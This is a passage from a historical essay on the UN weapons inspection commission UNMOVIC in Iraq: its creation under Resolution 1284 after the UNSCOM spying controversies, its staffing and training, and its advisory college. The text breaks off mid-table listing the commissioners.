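# UNMOVIC: the redesign of UN weapons inspection in Iraq and its closure in 2007

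## Why the Security Council replaced UNSCOM, and what Resolution 1284 ordered

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) on 17 December 1999 to check that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles and was not making new ones. It replaced the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which had done this work from 1991 to 1998. UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for 16 weeks in 2002 and 2003, left shortly before the US-led invasion and never returned. The Council closed it in June 2007.

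UNSCOM had destroyed a great deal of weaponry, but by early 1999 several governments no longer believed that it worked only for the UN. The Council wrote UNMOVIC's rules to correct particular faults in UNSCOM, so each part of the design can be judged by whether it did what the Council wanted. Anyone planning a body to verify agreements on artificial intelligence faces some of the same choices, such as who employs the inspectors and who can shut down inspections.

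### The 1991 ceasefire and the first inspectors

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the Security Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq within days. After a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out, the Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes such decisions binding on every member state. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, described the terms in the Arms Control Today interview *Shifting Priorities* (2000). Iraq had to declare its banned weapons. UNSCOM had to verify the declarations, supervise the destruction of the weapons, and set up ongoing monitoring to check that Iraq did not restart the banned programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, did the same for nuclear weapons.

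Iraq cooperated, to the extent that it did, because of the embargo, which the Council would lift once Iraq had complied. Ekeus called the embargo both the carrot and the stick.

To monitor a factory, inspectors returned with a list of its machines and asked about anything new. According to Ekeus, this caused few complaints. The confrontations came when UNSCOM searched for things that Iraq had not declared.

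UNSCOM was formally a subsidiary organ of the Security Council, meaning a body that the Council can create and close by resolution. Its Executive Chairman hired the staff and answered only to the Council. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, reported that a UN spokesman noted that Secretary-General Kofi Annan had no operational oversight of UNSCOM and knew little about its daily work.

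That arrangement depended on agreement within the Council, whose members were often divided from 1997. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003), a collection of the Council's texts, shows that five members, including Russia, China and France, abstained in October 1997 on a resolution that threatened Iraqi officials with travel restrictions for blocking inspectors. It also shows that the Council was unanimous in 1998 when it condemned Iraq for stopping inspections on 5 August and monitoring on 31 October. On 16 December UNSCOM and the IAEA withdrew their staff, immediately before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. Afterwards, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Iraq refused to discuss new inspectors until the Council had lifted sanctions.

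### Borrowed staff, shared intelligence and a powerful chairman

Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and kept paying them. Ekeus defended this arrangement, saying that the Council had wanted a cheap and capable operation without a permanent bureaucracy, and that the experts signed the same contract terms as other UN field staff. But governments could also recall the experts they lent. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that UNSCOM's director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, clashed repeatedly with an American engineer who would not explain his work on UNSCOM's own camera system, and that Washington recalled the colonel rather than the engineer.

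China complained most loudly about the chairman, Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus. Its ambassador, Qin Huasun, told the Council that UNSCOM under Butler had misled it, brought chemical agents into Baghdad without permission and decided by itself to withdraw in December 1998. Malaysia's ambassador blamed the bombing on a report by Butler. Both governments wanted sanctions lifted, but UNSCOM's structure made the chairman easier to attack because there was no intermediary between him and a divided Council.

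In early 1999, press reports also conflated several claims about spying linked to UNSCOM. The evidence for some of these claims is much stronger than for others.

The best documented is an eavesdropping operation, code-named Shake the Tree, that UNSCOM's leaders knew about. According to the first press accounts, reposted by Global Policy Forum, a team at UNSCOM's Baghdad headquarters listened from February 1996 to the Iraqi units that hid weapons material from inspectors. Time reported that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector and former US Marine, got the scanners from Israeli intelligence and that inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks. Unnamed officials cited in The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges* said a device later sent the intercepts by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which passed some of them back to UNSCOM.

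The Clinton administration confirmed the core of this in January 1999. It had installed interception equipment at UNSCOM's request, and officials said that Washington had given Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The rest, which officials called a by-product, was valuable because the units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. The Washington Post and the Boston Globe also reported that the material had helped the United States choose targets for the December bombing, but no official confirmed this. Butler denied that UNSCOM had ever spied for anyone.

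US officials gave differing accounts of whether American agents had served on the inspection teams. On 6 January, US officials said that spies had worked undercover on the teams, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Solomon's *war and forgetfulness a bloody media game*. The next day, a senior official told invited reporters that everyone the United States had placed in UNSCOM worked for UNSCOM.

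Gellman's report of 2 March 1999 described a second operation, which UNSCOM knew nothing about. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and until 1996 inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996 UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. Gellman wrote that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they hid antennas inside to pick up microwave traffic between Iraqi army commanders. This traffic had almost nothing to do with banned weapons, and one inspector remarked that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

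This account rests on unnamed US government employees and classified documents. Washington never confirmed it, but spokesmen for the White House, the Pentagon, the State Department and the CIA all declined to repeat their earlier denials, which they would have had little reason to do if the story were false. Ekeus did not believe it at the time because, he said, the relays stood in the open and Iraqi technicians constantly took them apart and would have noticed. By July 2002 he had partly changed his mind. In BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002), he accused the United States and other countries of using the inspections to learn how Iraq's security services were organised and where Saddam Hussein was. Iraq's foreign minister soon sent the interview to the UN as proof of espionage, in a letter that Aldouri forwarded to the Secretary-General (*Ekeus accuses the United States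 of spying on Iraq*, Aldouri 2002).

The two operations call for different remedies. A rule against passing intelligence to governments would have stopped the sharing of the scanner intercepts, because UNSCOM's leaders took part in that sharing, but it would not have stopped the use of hidden antennas. To prevent that, an inspectorate has to choose its own technicians and control its own equipment.

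### The Amorim panel

On 30 January 1999, after the first spying stories but before Gellman's, the Council set up three panels on Iraq under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN. The panel on disarmament and monitoring had 20 members, including 11 from UNSCOM (Duelfer among them) and three from the IAEA. It met for five days in February and six in March, and delivered its report, UN document S/1999/356, on 27 March.

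The panel found that the inspectors had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes and that important gaps remained. The Congressional Research Service collection reprints its inventory:

| Area | Destroyed, removed or accounted for | Still open in March 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | All weapon-usable material out of Iraq by February 1994; a coherent picture of the whole programme | Some technical documents; foreign help; evidence that Iraq had abandoned the programme |
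| Missiles | 817 of 819 imported missiles of banned range; all declared mobile launchers for the Al Hussein class | Remnants of 50 conventional warheads; seven Iraqi-made missiles; propellant |
| Chemical | Over 88,000 munitions; over 600 tonnes of agent; some 4,000 tonnes of precursor chemicals | 550 mustard-gas shells that Iraq said it had lost; 500 bombs; the extent of work on the nerve agent VX |
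| Biological | Al Hakam, the main declared factory; some 22 tonnes of growth media from other sites | A full account of the programme, which Iraq had concealed until 1995 |

The right-hand column lists what diplomats came to call unresolved disarmament issues, meaning banned items or activities whose fate Iraq had not documented. A listing does not show that the item still existed. The panel accepted that some doubt would always remain in a search for things that are easy to hide, and it left the Council to make the political judgement of how much doubt was tolerable. It also mentioned a possible "point of impasse", with the inspectors learning less each year.

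The panel's main proposal was to merge disarmament with monitoring. UNSCOM had kept them separate because its monitoring plan assumed that Iraq would first make a full disclosure, so monitoring teams left the search for old weapons to other teams. The panel pointed out that both jobs use no-notice visits, samples, interviews, documents and aerial pictures. A "reinforced" monitoring system could therefore work through the remaining gaps while it watched for new activity. It would need no new legal rights, because the monitoring plans that the Council approved in Resolution 715 of October 1991 already contained the necessary rights, which UNSCOM had never fully used.

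Merging disarmament and monitoring was a technical idea, but it also had a political use. The United States and Britain insisted that Iraq disarm completely before sanctions ended, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift sanctions and rely on monitoring. Under a merged system, the Council could move on to monitoring without declaring that Iraq had fully disarmed. The drawback for Iraq was that monitoring, until then the less contentious part of the work, would become more intrusive.

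The panel wanted the successor to have "a clear United Nations identity". The UN should employ inspectors directly wherever it could and rely less on cost-free experts, who work for the UN while a government pays them. Staff should come under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from governments and forbids governments to try to influence them. The new body should receive intelligence from governments but give them none. The panel also asked for independent procurement of monitoring equipment, which would have closed the route that Gellman described. It suggested a collegiate commission that would oversee the work in general and could hear Iraq's complaints about inspections.

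Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, read the conclusions as generally supportive of UNSCOM, which is unsurprising because 14 of the panel's 20 members came from the two inspectorates. Their background gives the staffing recommendations more weight, however, because people who had worked under the loan system were advising the Council to cut it back.

The largest problem was that any system needed Iraq's acceptance. The panel admitted that it could not solve this, and ended its report by calling how to get that acceptance "the fundamental question before the Security Council".

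### What the resolution ordered

The Council took almost nine months to turn the panel's advice into Resolution 1284. The UN press record of the meeting, *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999), contains much of the resolution's text and the speeches.

Paragraph 1 replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, a subsidiary body of the Council with no expiry date. Paragraph 2 gave UNMOVIC its predecessor's responsibilities in the form the panel had recommended. It would run the reinforced monitoring system, address unresolved disarmament issues and identify further sites to monitor. Paragraph 3 left the nuclear work with the IAEA. Paragraph 4 required Iraq to give "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any area, facility, equipment, record or means of transport, and to any official or other person under the government's authority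 whom UNMOVIC wished to interview.

The next two paragraphs addressed UNSCOM's faults. The Secretary-General had 30 days to appoint an Executive Chairman, subject to the Council's approval, and was to appoint a College of Commissioners to advise the chairman. The chairman then had 45 days to submit an organisational plan, also for the Council's approval. His staff would be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, drawn from the broadest possible range of countries and trained in Iraqi culture as well as the technical work. An earlier draft had explicitly allowed him to hire UNSCOM's staff, but the negotiators removed that provision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Replaces UNSCOM; Paves Way for Inspections, Sanctions Relief*. Under paragraph 11, UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's assets, debts and archives. Paragraph 12 required a report to the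 Council every three months.

Paragraph 7 was central to the bargain with Iraq. It required UNMOVIC and the IAEA each to draw up a work programme for the Council's approval within 60 days of both starting work in the country. Each programme had to list the "key remaining disarmament tasks", and what Iraq had to do for each task had to be "clearly defined and precise". The aim was to prevent the requirements from changing later. Ekeus had resisted this kind of list at UNSCOM, arguing that inspectors discover new facts as they go and cannot know at the outset where an investigation will lead. He added that Iraq had always wanted a list because a list is easier to complete.

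He also found it striking that the resolution does not mention investigating and eliminating Iraqi weapons. He thought UNMOVIC kept all of UNSCOM's powers through the resolution's references to Resolution 687, but he took the polite wording as a hint that the Council no longer expected its inspectors to search very hard.

Iraq's reward came in paragraphs 33 to 39. Relief would follow in this order:

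1. UNMOVIC and the IAEA start work in Iraq and get their work programmes approved.
2. Both report that the reinforced monitoring system is fully operational.
3. For 120 days after those reports, Iraq cooperates "in all respects", and the chairman takes progress on the key tasks as a basis for his assessment.
4. The Council suspends the embargo on civilian trade for 120 days at a time, after it has agreed on financial controls to keep banned items out.
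5. If the head of either inspectorate reports that Iraq is not cooperating, the suspension ends on the fifth working day, unless the Council decides otherwise.

In Resolution 1284, the Council only "expresses its intention" to suspend sanctions, but it "decides" that they will return if the chairman reports against Iraq. Suspending sanctions therefore required a new vote, as did renewing the suspension every 120 days, and the United States or Britain could veto either. After a negative report, stopping the sanctions from returning also required a vote that either country could veto. The terms for ending sanctions permanently were still those of Resolution 687.

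This also gave one official great power, because a single adverse report from the Executive Chairman could restore the embargo on Iraq within about a week. The Council placed more checks on the post than it had on UNSCOM's chairman, but it also gave the post more leverage.

Paragraph 9 of Resolution 1284 made Iraq's government liable for the full costs of UNMOVIC and of the IAEA's work in Iraq. UNSCOM had been funded first from frozen Iraqi assets and later from Iraqi oil revenue. UNMOVIC drew its funds from the oil-for-food programme, under which Iraq's oil revenue went into an account that the UN controlled and Iraq used it to buy civilian goods. Because none of UNMOVIC's money came from the ordinary UN budget, no group of member states could cut off the inspectors' funding by withholding contributions. The Amorim panel had asked for a long-term and independent source of money, but the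 account was part of the sanctions system and would last only as long as the sanctions did.

Paragraph 15 granted one part of the reward immediately, regardless of inspections, by removing the ceiling on Iraq's oil exports, which had been $5.26 billion in each six-month phase of the programme.

### The vote

Eleven members voted for the resolution and none against. Russia, China, France and Malaysia abstained.

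Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador, blamed the United States and Britain for the collapse of inspections. He acknowledged that the sponsors had made real changes, such as referring to "progress" on the tasks where earlier drafts had demanded full completion, but he suspected that the remaining vagueness would put off the end of sanctions forever. He said Russia would not block the text but did not feel bound to go along with the use of force to implement it. China wanted sanctions to be suspended automatically after a positive report and the Council to have absolute control over the new commission. Malaysia objected that the text set no date for a final end to sanctions and that the Council had refused to hear Iraq first.

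France made the most specific criticism. Nobody had yet defined the financial controls that would apply during a suspension of sanctions, so the Council was asking Iraq to admit inspectors without knowing what would follow. The test for suspension was also ambiguous. France held that progress on the tasks counted as cooperation and that cooperation earned suspension, while the American ambassador said only that the Council "could decide" whether to suspend sanctions if Iraq fulfilled its key remaining obligations. The Council adopted the text without resolving this difference.

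Ekeus thought that China, France and Russia, the three permanent members that abstained, did so over sanctions and had almost no objection to the weapons provisions of Resolution 1284. The French and Russian speeches mostly support his view. China's complaints about UNSCOM's conduct were too long and specific to be only a cover for its objections to sanctions.

The Dutch ambassador, Peter van Walsum, voted in favour but was irritated that the sponsors had repeatedly made concessions to Russia, China and France without winning over any of them. He warned that the concessions would make the Council's aims harder to reach and that the new body's complicated structure could produce "micromanagement and operational paralysis". Namibia's ambassador, who also voted in favour, worried about whether anyone could implement a resolution from a divided Council.

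### Choosing the chairman

The first deadline fell on 17 January 2000. Annan had proposed about 25 names to Council members, who agreed on none of them. According to Ekeus, only one of the 25 had his own government's backing, because the job looked so thankless. On the last day Annan nominated Ekeus, although Ekeus had asked him not to.

Russia, China and France objected to Ekeus. They wanted a clean break with UNSCOM and did not expect Iraq to deal with its former head. Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, called him "old wine in a new bottle", as McMahon (2000) reported for Radio Free Europe. American officials complained that the objectors were giving Iraq a veto, and kept supporting Ekeus until at least 24 January.

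France then proposed another Swede, Hans Blix, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Picks a Chief Iraq Arms Inspector*. Blix had run the IAEA from 1981 to 1997 and overseen its first six years of inspections in Iraq after the war. But the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Says 'No' to Ekeus, Agrees on Blix* noted that under him, before 1991, the IAEA's annual inspections had missed Iraq's crash programme to build a nuclear weapon. The Council agreed on him unanimously on 26 January.

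Blix took office on 1 March and submitted his organisational plan on 6 April, within the 45-day deadline. The Council approved it quickly. Rice (2000), in *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*, attributed this to the plan's careful wording, which left the disputed disarmament tasks for later. Lavrov still wrote to Annan a week afterwards to reserve Russia's position. Blix encouraged former UNSCOM staff to apply, regardless of what the negotiators had cut from the resolution. He planned to hire a small core staff immediately and the full inspection teams once Iraq admitted inspectors.

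### Iraq's refusal, 2000 to 2002

Iraq rejected the resolution before the Council adopted it and maintained that refusal for more than two and a half years. Vice-President Taha Yassin Ramadan told a Russian envoy in February 2000 that Iraq would not readmit spies under cover of inspection. Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Sign of UNMOVIC Beginning Work* (2000) reports that in March he described the plan as a protectorate under endless sanctions. Aziz repeated the refusal on 17 April, days after the Council had approved Blix's plan. Iraq did let an IAEA team visit its declared nuclear material in January 2000 under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA said this could not replace inspections under the Council's resolutions.

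The spying gave Iraq a good public argument for its refusal, but the sanctions terms probably mattered more. Resolution 687 had at least promised to lift the embargo. Ekeus pointed out that a suspension was worse for Baghdad, because one report could end it and no government can plan an economy 120 days at a time. The Iraq Inquiry, the British public inquiry into the war, reached a similar view. Its *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002* attributes Iraq's refusal to the lack of any certain end to sanctions, and adds that Iraq apparently hoped to see them suspended or eroded without doing much. Resolution 1284 had slightly encouraged that hope by letting Iraq export as much oil as it could pump, even with no inspectors in the country.

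The redesign did little to persuade Iraq to readmit inspectors. The Council had changed who would employ them and who would advise their chairman, but Ramadan went on calling them spies. Talks between Annan and Iraq's foreign minister on readmitting them were still failing in July 2002. By then American policy had changed. Blix, in a later conversation with Intellect Interviews, traced Iraq's change of mind to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the faction in Washington that wanted to remove Saddam Hussein grew stronger. In November 2002 the Council adopted Resolution 1441, which offered Iraq a final opportunity to comply and recalled its warnings of "serious consequences". On 13 November Annan forwarded a letter in which Iraq's foreign minister wrote that Iraq was ready to receive the inspectors. UNMOVIC had existed for almost three years without entering Iraq, and the threat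 of war seems to have persuaded Iraq to admit it after the offer of suspended sanctions had failed.

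## Inspectors employed by the UN, and how they were recruited and trained

While Iraq kept it out, UNMOVIC spent much of its time hiring and training staff. Hans Blix set out how he would do this in the *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, dated 6 April 2000. UNSCOM had borrowed most of its experts from governments, but the UN would pay most of UNMOVIC's staff itself, and Article 100 of the UN Charter would bar governments from instructing them.

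Blix kept one exception that let UNMOVIC borrow cost-free experts from governments, but only in special circumstances and with his express approval. Rice reported in *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food* that Blix meant to end the practice eventually and to require complete allegiance to the UN from everyone he hired.

Article 101 of the UN Charter required Blix to hire for efficiency, competence and integrity, and Resolution 1284 required him to recruit from the broadest possible range of countries. These aims were hard to combine. In a June 2000 interview with Arms Control Today, *Anticipating Inspections*, Blix said that some parts of the world, notably Africa, had no expertise in weapons of mass destruction and that finding people there would be much more difficult.

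Because Iraq still refused to let inspectors in, Blix began with the core staff in New York, 40 people according to the Acronym Institute, and left the full inspection teams for later. In the meantime he would build up a roster of outside experts whom UNMOVIC trained in advance and could call up on UN contracts.

### Four divisions

Blix divided the staff among four divisions and an administrative service. The Division of Planning and Operations proposed which sites to inspect and when, assembled the teams and carried out the inspections. The Division of Analysis and Assessment interpreted the findings. The Division of Information ran the database and the archives, analysed aerial and satellite images, and tracked Iraq's imports of dual-use items (those with both civilian and weapons uses). It also received intelligence from governments through a single office. The Division of Technical Support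 and Training supplied equipment, transport and laboratories, and ran the training courses.

The planning and analysis divisions had matching units for biological weapons, chemical weapons, missiles and sites that combined several of these. Two groups of specialists therefore worked on each biological inspection. The planners proposed a site and chose a team, which sent its written reports to New York through UNMOVIC's centre in Baghdad. The analysts compared the findings with import records, overhead pictures and outside information, and suggested further sites. The planners used this analysis to prepare the next inspection.

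Blix also asked the analysts to assess how effective the inspections were and whether Iraq was complying. He probably separated them from the planners because people who have chosen a site and led a team there are badly placed to judge whether the visit was worth making. The separation was only partial, since the two division heads drafted the quarterly report to the Council together and Blix expected their units to cooperate closely. Headquarters had about 40 professionals, so each unit can have had only a few people, and a strict separation would have left both sides short of information. A separate official, the Activity Evaluation Officer, reviewed how UNMOVIC worked as a whole and reported weaknesses to the chairman.

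Russia had asked for one more unit, a group of political advisers to handle friction with Iraq, but Blix left it out. He told Arms Control Today that he would have senior advisers who knew the thinking in Washington, Moscow and Beijing, but that he would decide for himself when they disagreed.

Gellman's report of antennas hidden in UNSCOM's camera relays had exposed a weakness that better staff contracts could not fix. Blix's plan addressed it by having UNMOVIC's own technical division install and maintain all its equipment. UNMOVIC would still obtain some equipment with the help of governments, so it also needed staff who could recognise a component that did not belong.

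### From application to inspection team

Blix started looking for candidates before the Council had approved his plan. On 13 March 2000 he wrote to every UN member state, and to Switzerland, which was then only an observer, asking for help finding specialists. According to UNMOVIC's *First quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000), many people also applied on their own initiative. Later the commission sought out candidates itself. Brian Mullady, a former US Army colonel who ran its information, technical support and training division, told The Herald that he had flown to places including Nepal, Beijing, Seoul and Vienna to recruit.

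A missile engineer could be nominated by a government or apply to UNMOVIC directly. Either way, the next step was an interview. If it went well, the engineer might get a post at headquarters or a place on a training course that could lead to the roster. Only people who had been through UNMOVIC's training were put on the roster.

The basic course lasted about a month. UNMOVIC's *Second quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000) describes the first, which ran in the United States from 11 July to 10 August 2000 with 44 trainees of 19 nationalities. The trainees began with UNSCOM's history, UNMOVIC's mandate, the legal rights of inspectors and Iraq's obligations. They then studied Iraq's banned programmes and dual-use technology, and split into groups for chemical, biological, missile, and export and import work. The course also covered inspection techniques and safety on contaminated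 or dangerous sites.

Academics from Columbia University taught the cultural part, which covered Iraq's history, economy, politics, society and religion. Blix's plan had linked this to handling national sensitivities and adversarial situations, so it had a practical purpose for inspectors who would arrive unannounced at Iraqi factories and offices. Blix opened the fifth course himself with a lecture on the wider purpose of inspection, which he said the later classes were unlikely to cover (Blix 2002, *Introductory lecture*).

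Lecturers taught the first three courses without a fee, and host governments provided free safety training and visits to relevant sites. This kept costs down, but UNMOVIC still relied on governments to train inspectors it wanted to be independent of them.

According to UNMOVIC's *Third quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000), the commission expected to add 49 of the 58 participants in its second training course to its roster. In November 2000 it wrote to governments again to ensure that it had enough candidates for the third course.

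After the course, a trainee would have gone home to wait. UNMOVIC sent its trainees a newsletter, and from April 2001 it invited some of them back for specialised training. UNMOVIC's *Seventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001) describes an 11-day course on biological weapons for about 20 people, and sessions in New York for headquarters staff who might become chief inspectors. By then UNMOVIC had almost finished a handbook of policies and procedures, so that inspectors in the field would not have to look up their rights in Security Council resolutions. More than 80 people from the roster had taken specialised courses by May 2002, according to UNMOVIC's *Ninth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002).

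When UNMOVIC needed the engineer, it would offer a UN contract. The planning division would then assign the engineer to a team based on the mission's aims and propose a chief inspector, whom the chairman appointed. In Iraq, the team would follow specific instructions from New York, while the head of the Baghdad centre coordinated its work with that of the resident inspectors. The resident inspectors periodically swapped places with headquarters staff, so some of the people planning inspections had recently carried them out.

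### How large the staff became

The table gives the figures that UNMOVIC reported to the Council while it waited to enter Iraq. The figures for the third and fourth courses come from UNMOVIC's *Fourth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* and *Sixth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (both 2001).

| Date of report | Professionals at headquarters | People on the roster | Most recent basic course |
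|---|---|---|---|
| August 2000 | 42, of 20 nationalities | not given | First, United States: 44 people of 19 nationalities |
| December 2000 | 43, from 20 countries | 23, before the second course ended | Second, France: 58 people of 23 nationalities |
| February 2001 | 44, from 21 countries | over 120, expected after the third course | Third, mainly Vienna: 52 people of 24 nationalities |
| August 2001 | not given | 178 | Fourth, Canada: 59 people from 24 countries |
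| November 2001 | 46, of 24 nationalities | 180, of 36 nationalities | None since the fourth |
| May 2002 | 58, of 24 nationalities | 230, of 44 nationalities | Fifth, Switzerland: 54 people of 28 nationalities |

Headquarters staff hardly grew until 2002, partly by design and partly because a shortage of office space in New York held back recruitment to vacant posts in the first year. Staff numbers rose in 2002 because Blix was filling empty posts now that Iraq had begun to discuss inspections, and because the Council had given UNMOVIC the extra job of checking Iraq's import contracts for goods with military uses. About 2,000 contracts were already waiting for review, so some of the new staff were analysts who did not carry out inspections.

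The roster grew much faster and seems to have lost few people. By August 2001, 213 people had attended the basic courses and 178 were on the roster. By May 2002, 267 had attended and about 230 were on the roster. At both dates, roughly 35 of those trained were not on the roster, and many of them had probably taken jobs at headquarters. In June 2000 Blix had said that keeping staff waiting for six months might become a problem, but the first trainees waited more than two years.

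Only part of the roster was in Iraq at any one time. About two months after inspections began in November 2002, UNMOVIC had more than 100 inspectors and 58 support staff in the country, according to Sanctions and Security (2020).

Training continued for four years after the inspectors left Iraq. On 29 June 2007, Demetrius Perricos, the acting Executive Chairman, told the Security Council that UNMOVIC had held 39 courses (UN Security Council, *The situation concerning Iraq*, 2007). The last, on petrochemical technology, had ended in Qatar a week earlier and was the first in the Middle East. Perricos thanked 13 other governments for supporting the earlier courses, including every permanent member of the Council except Russia, which had also had the most reservations about Blix's plan.

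Perricos put the roster at 380 experts, while the Herald reported 350 people in 63 countries. Rounding or a few departures could explain the difference. On either count, the roster had grown by at least half since May 2002, although nobody on it had been able to inspect Iraq since March 2003.

### The dispute over experience

UNSCOM had lost most of its institutional knowledge before Blix arrived. About two thirds of its professional staff had left by April 2000, and he expected more to follow. Remaining staff on government contracts had to compete with outside applicants for UN contracts. Some governments wanted UNMOVIC to hire nobody from UNSCOM. Blix rejected this and told Arms Control Today that he wanted "both innovation and institutional memory", although he expected newcomers to outnumber the veterans by a good margin.

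Blix said that most people had left after UNSCOM's work in Baghdad collapsed at the end of 1998, a year before the Council created UNMOVIC, so most of this loss cannot fairly be blamed on the new hiring rules. The loan system may well have made the loss worse, because experts lent by governments for a task had little reason to stay in New York once the task stopped.

The complaint about inexperience became public when inspections were about to resume. The Christian Science Monitor published *Inexperience marks team of inspectors* in November 2002. The Wisconsin Project, a Washington group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, also objected in *Why Iraq Will Defeat Arms Inspectors* that most of the inspectors had little experience in Iraq. In March the Congressional Research Service (2003) warned that the new recruitment rules might hinder inspections.

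The critics had a reasonable point, because a course can teach someone how a fermenter works and what Iraq had declared, but it is a poor substitute for having watched Iraqi officials hide things. Peter Prosser, who headed UNMOVIC's biological analysis section, told The Herald that he used to ask David Kelly, a British biological weapons specialist at UNSCOM, to brief his team in Iraq. He thought they learned more from Kelly in an hour and a half than from Prosser himself in a week and a half.

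Since 2000, UNMOVIC had kept some veterans, and its new staff had been scanning and studying more than a million documents inherited from UNSCOM. In August 2001 it told the Council that it was ready to do its job in an "independent, effective and non-provocative manner". Jon Wolfsthal of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, defended the new teams in The Christian Science Monitor, saying that people did not have to be experts in biological weapons to be useful, and that their nationality did not matter if they were trained and competent. The newspaper added that better equipment might make up for some of the inspectors' lack of experience.

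The Wisconsin Project's evidence also weakened its own case against using inexperienced inspectors. The Project wrote that Iraq had defeated UNSCOM's surprise visits more often than not, even after UNSCOM had years of practice, and concluded that newcomers would do worse. But if experienced teams usually failed, lack of experience cannot have been the main obstacle, and replacing veterans would do less harm than the critics supposed.

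Long experience with weapons could even mislead inspectors. Ewen Buchanan, who worked for both commissions, told The Herald about a case apparently from UNSCOM's time. Excellent weapons inspectors visited a plant that Iraq said made single-cell protein, a food product grown from microbes. Buchanan thought specialists in single-cell protein would have seen within five minutes that the plant could not have been making it. He also recalled that Iraqi plants lacked the containment equipment that inspectors expected from plants in other countries, so anyone looking for familiar safety features could miss a weapons site. A large roster of people from different industries was a sensible response, provided that planners picked the right ones.

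The new inspectors carried out 731 inspections in 16 weeks. They found some empty chemical warheads that Iraq had not declared, but no evidence that it had revived its banned programmes. Perricos told the UN Security Council that this agreed with the main conclusion of the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the invasion. The agreement suggests that the inspectors were competent and did not exaggerate what they saw. It is unclear whether they would have uncovered a well-hidden stockpile, because the later search found none.

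After the invasion, former UNSCOM inspectors used the same argument against the American search. The Independent reported their view that nobody had found the weapons because the "wrong experts" were looking. This explanation turned out to be wrong. Inexperience does weaken an inspectorate, but critics can also easily use it to dismiss a search that finds nothing.

### What a UN contract can and cannot change

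Experts lent to UNSCOM depended on the governments that sent them for their salaries and future promotion, and those governments could recall them, as Washington did with the director of operations. Under a UN contract, the Executive Chairman decided whether to keep or dismiss someone. Blix said in 2000 that he would throw out anyone he found also working for another agency.

Iraq's oil revenue funded the salaries (UNMOVIC, 2003), but Iraq had no say in who the inspectors were or what they earned. Their home governments had no direct control over their pay either.

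Inspectors on UN contracts kept their nationalities and their careers outside the UN. The UN did not pay the experts on its roster between assignments, so they earned their living elsewhere. For a specialist in nerve agents or missiles, the most likely employer was a defence ministry or a state laboratory. Someone who expected to return there in six months had a reason to keep that employer happy, even while the UN was paying them. Governments had also nominated many of the candidates. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids governments to exploit these ties, but it sets no penalty for those that do.

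An intelligence officer could still sign a UN contract. Blix's rule gave him clear grounds for dismissing an inspector who secretly worked for a government, but no new way of identifying one. For that he depended on confidentiality rules, on sharing details of sites and timing only with people who needed them, and on the alertness of colleagues from other countries. The mix of nationalities helped, because such an inspector would usually have had teammates from several other countries.

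The change also made UNMOVIC slower to build. In February 2001, UNMOVIC told the Council that it now had to recruit and train inspectors itself, which governments had done for UNSCOM, and that this took very considerable effort. Nine months after Blix took office, the roster had only 23 people. The delay did no harm because Iraq was refusing entry anyway, but if Iraq had accepted inspectors in the spring of 2000, Blix would have had to borrow experts from governments or delay inspections.

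Employing inspectors directly may also have had a political drawback. The Washington Institute's *Nuclear Arms Inspections in Iraq* (2002) described UNMOVIC as closer to the rest of the UN system than UNSCOM, which had relied on the support of the major Western countries. Those countries still contributed a great deal, including courses and satellite pictures. But a government with its own specialists on an inspection team learns about the work directly and perhaps has more reason to trust the results. Blix had to persuade the US and British governments to believe inspectors they had neither chosen nor paid.

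## The College of Commissioners and the route of a report to the Council

The College of Commissioners was a group of 16 appointees who advised Blix on policy and discussed his written reports before they went to the Security Council. It included an official from the US government and one from the British government, although neither government could choose UNMOVIC's inspectors. Because one adverse report could bring back the embargo on Iraq, governments had good reason to care who saw the drafts and who could change them.

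### The sixteen appointees

Kofi Annan announced the commissioners' appointments on 10 March 2000. The Council had to approve the chairman, but Resolution 1284 only required Annan to consult Blix and the Council's members about the commissioners. The difference did not matter at first because the members unanimously endorsed all of Annan's choices, according to the United Nations' *Press Briefing by Under-Secretary-General for Disarmament* (2000).

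The table groups the commissioners by their positions at the time, using the lists in *Secretary General Names Iraqi Weapons Commission Advisors* (Rice and Aita, 2000), published that month.

| Position in March 2000 | Commissioners |
|---|---|
| Officials from the Council's five permanent members | Robert Einhorn (US State Department), Paul Schulte (British Ministry of Defence), Thérèse Delpech (French Atomic Energy Commission), Yuriy Fedotov (Russian foreign ministry), Cong Guang (Chinese foreign ministry) |
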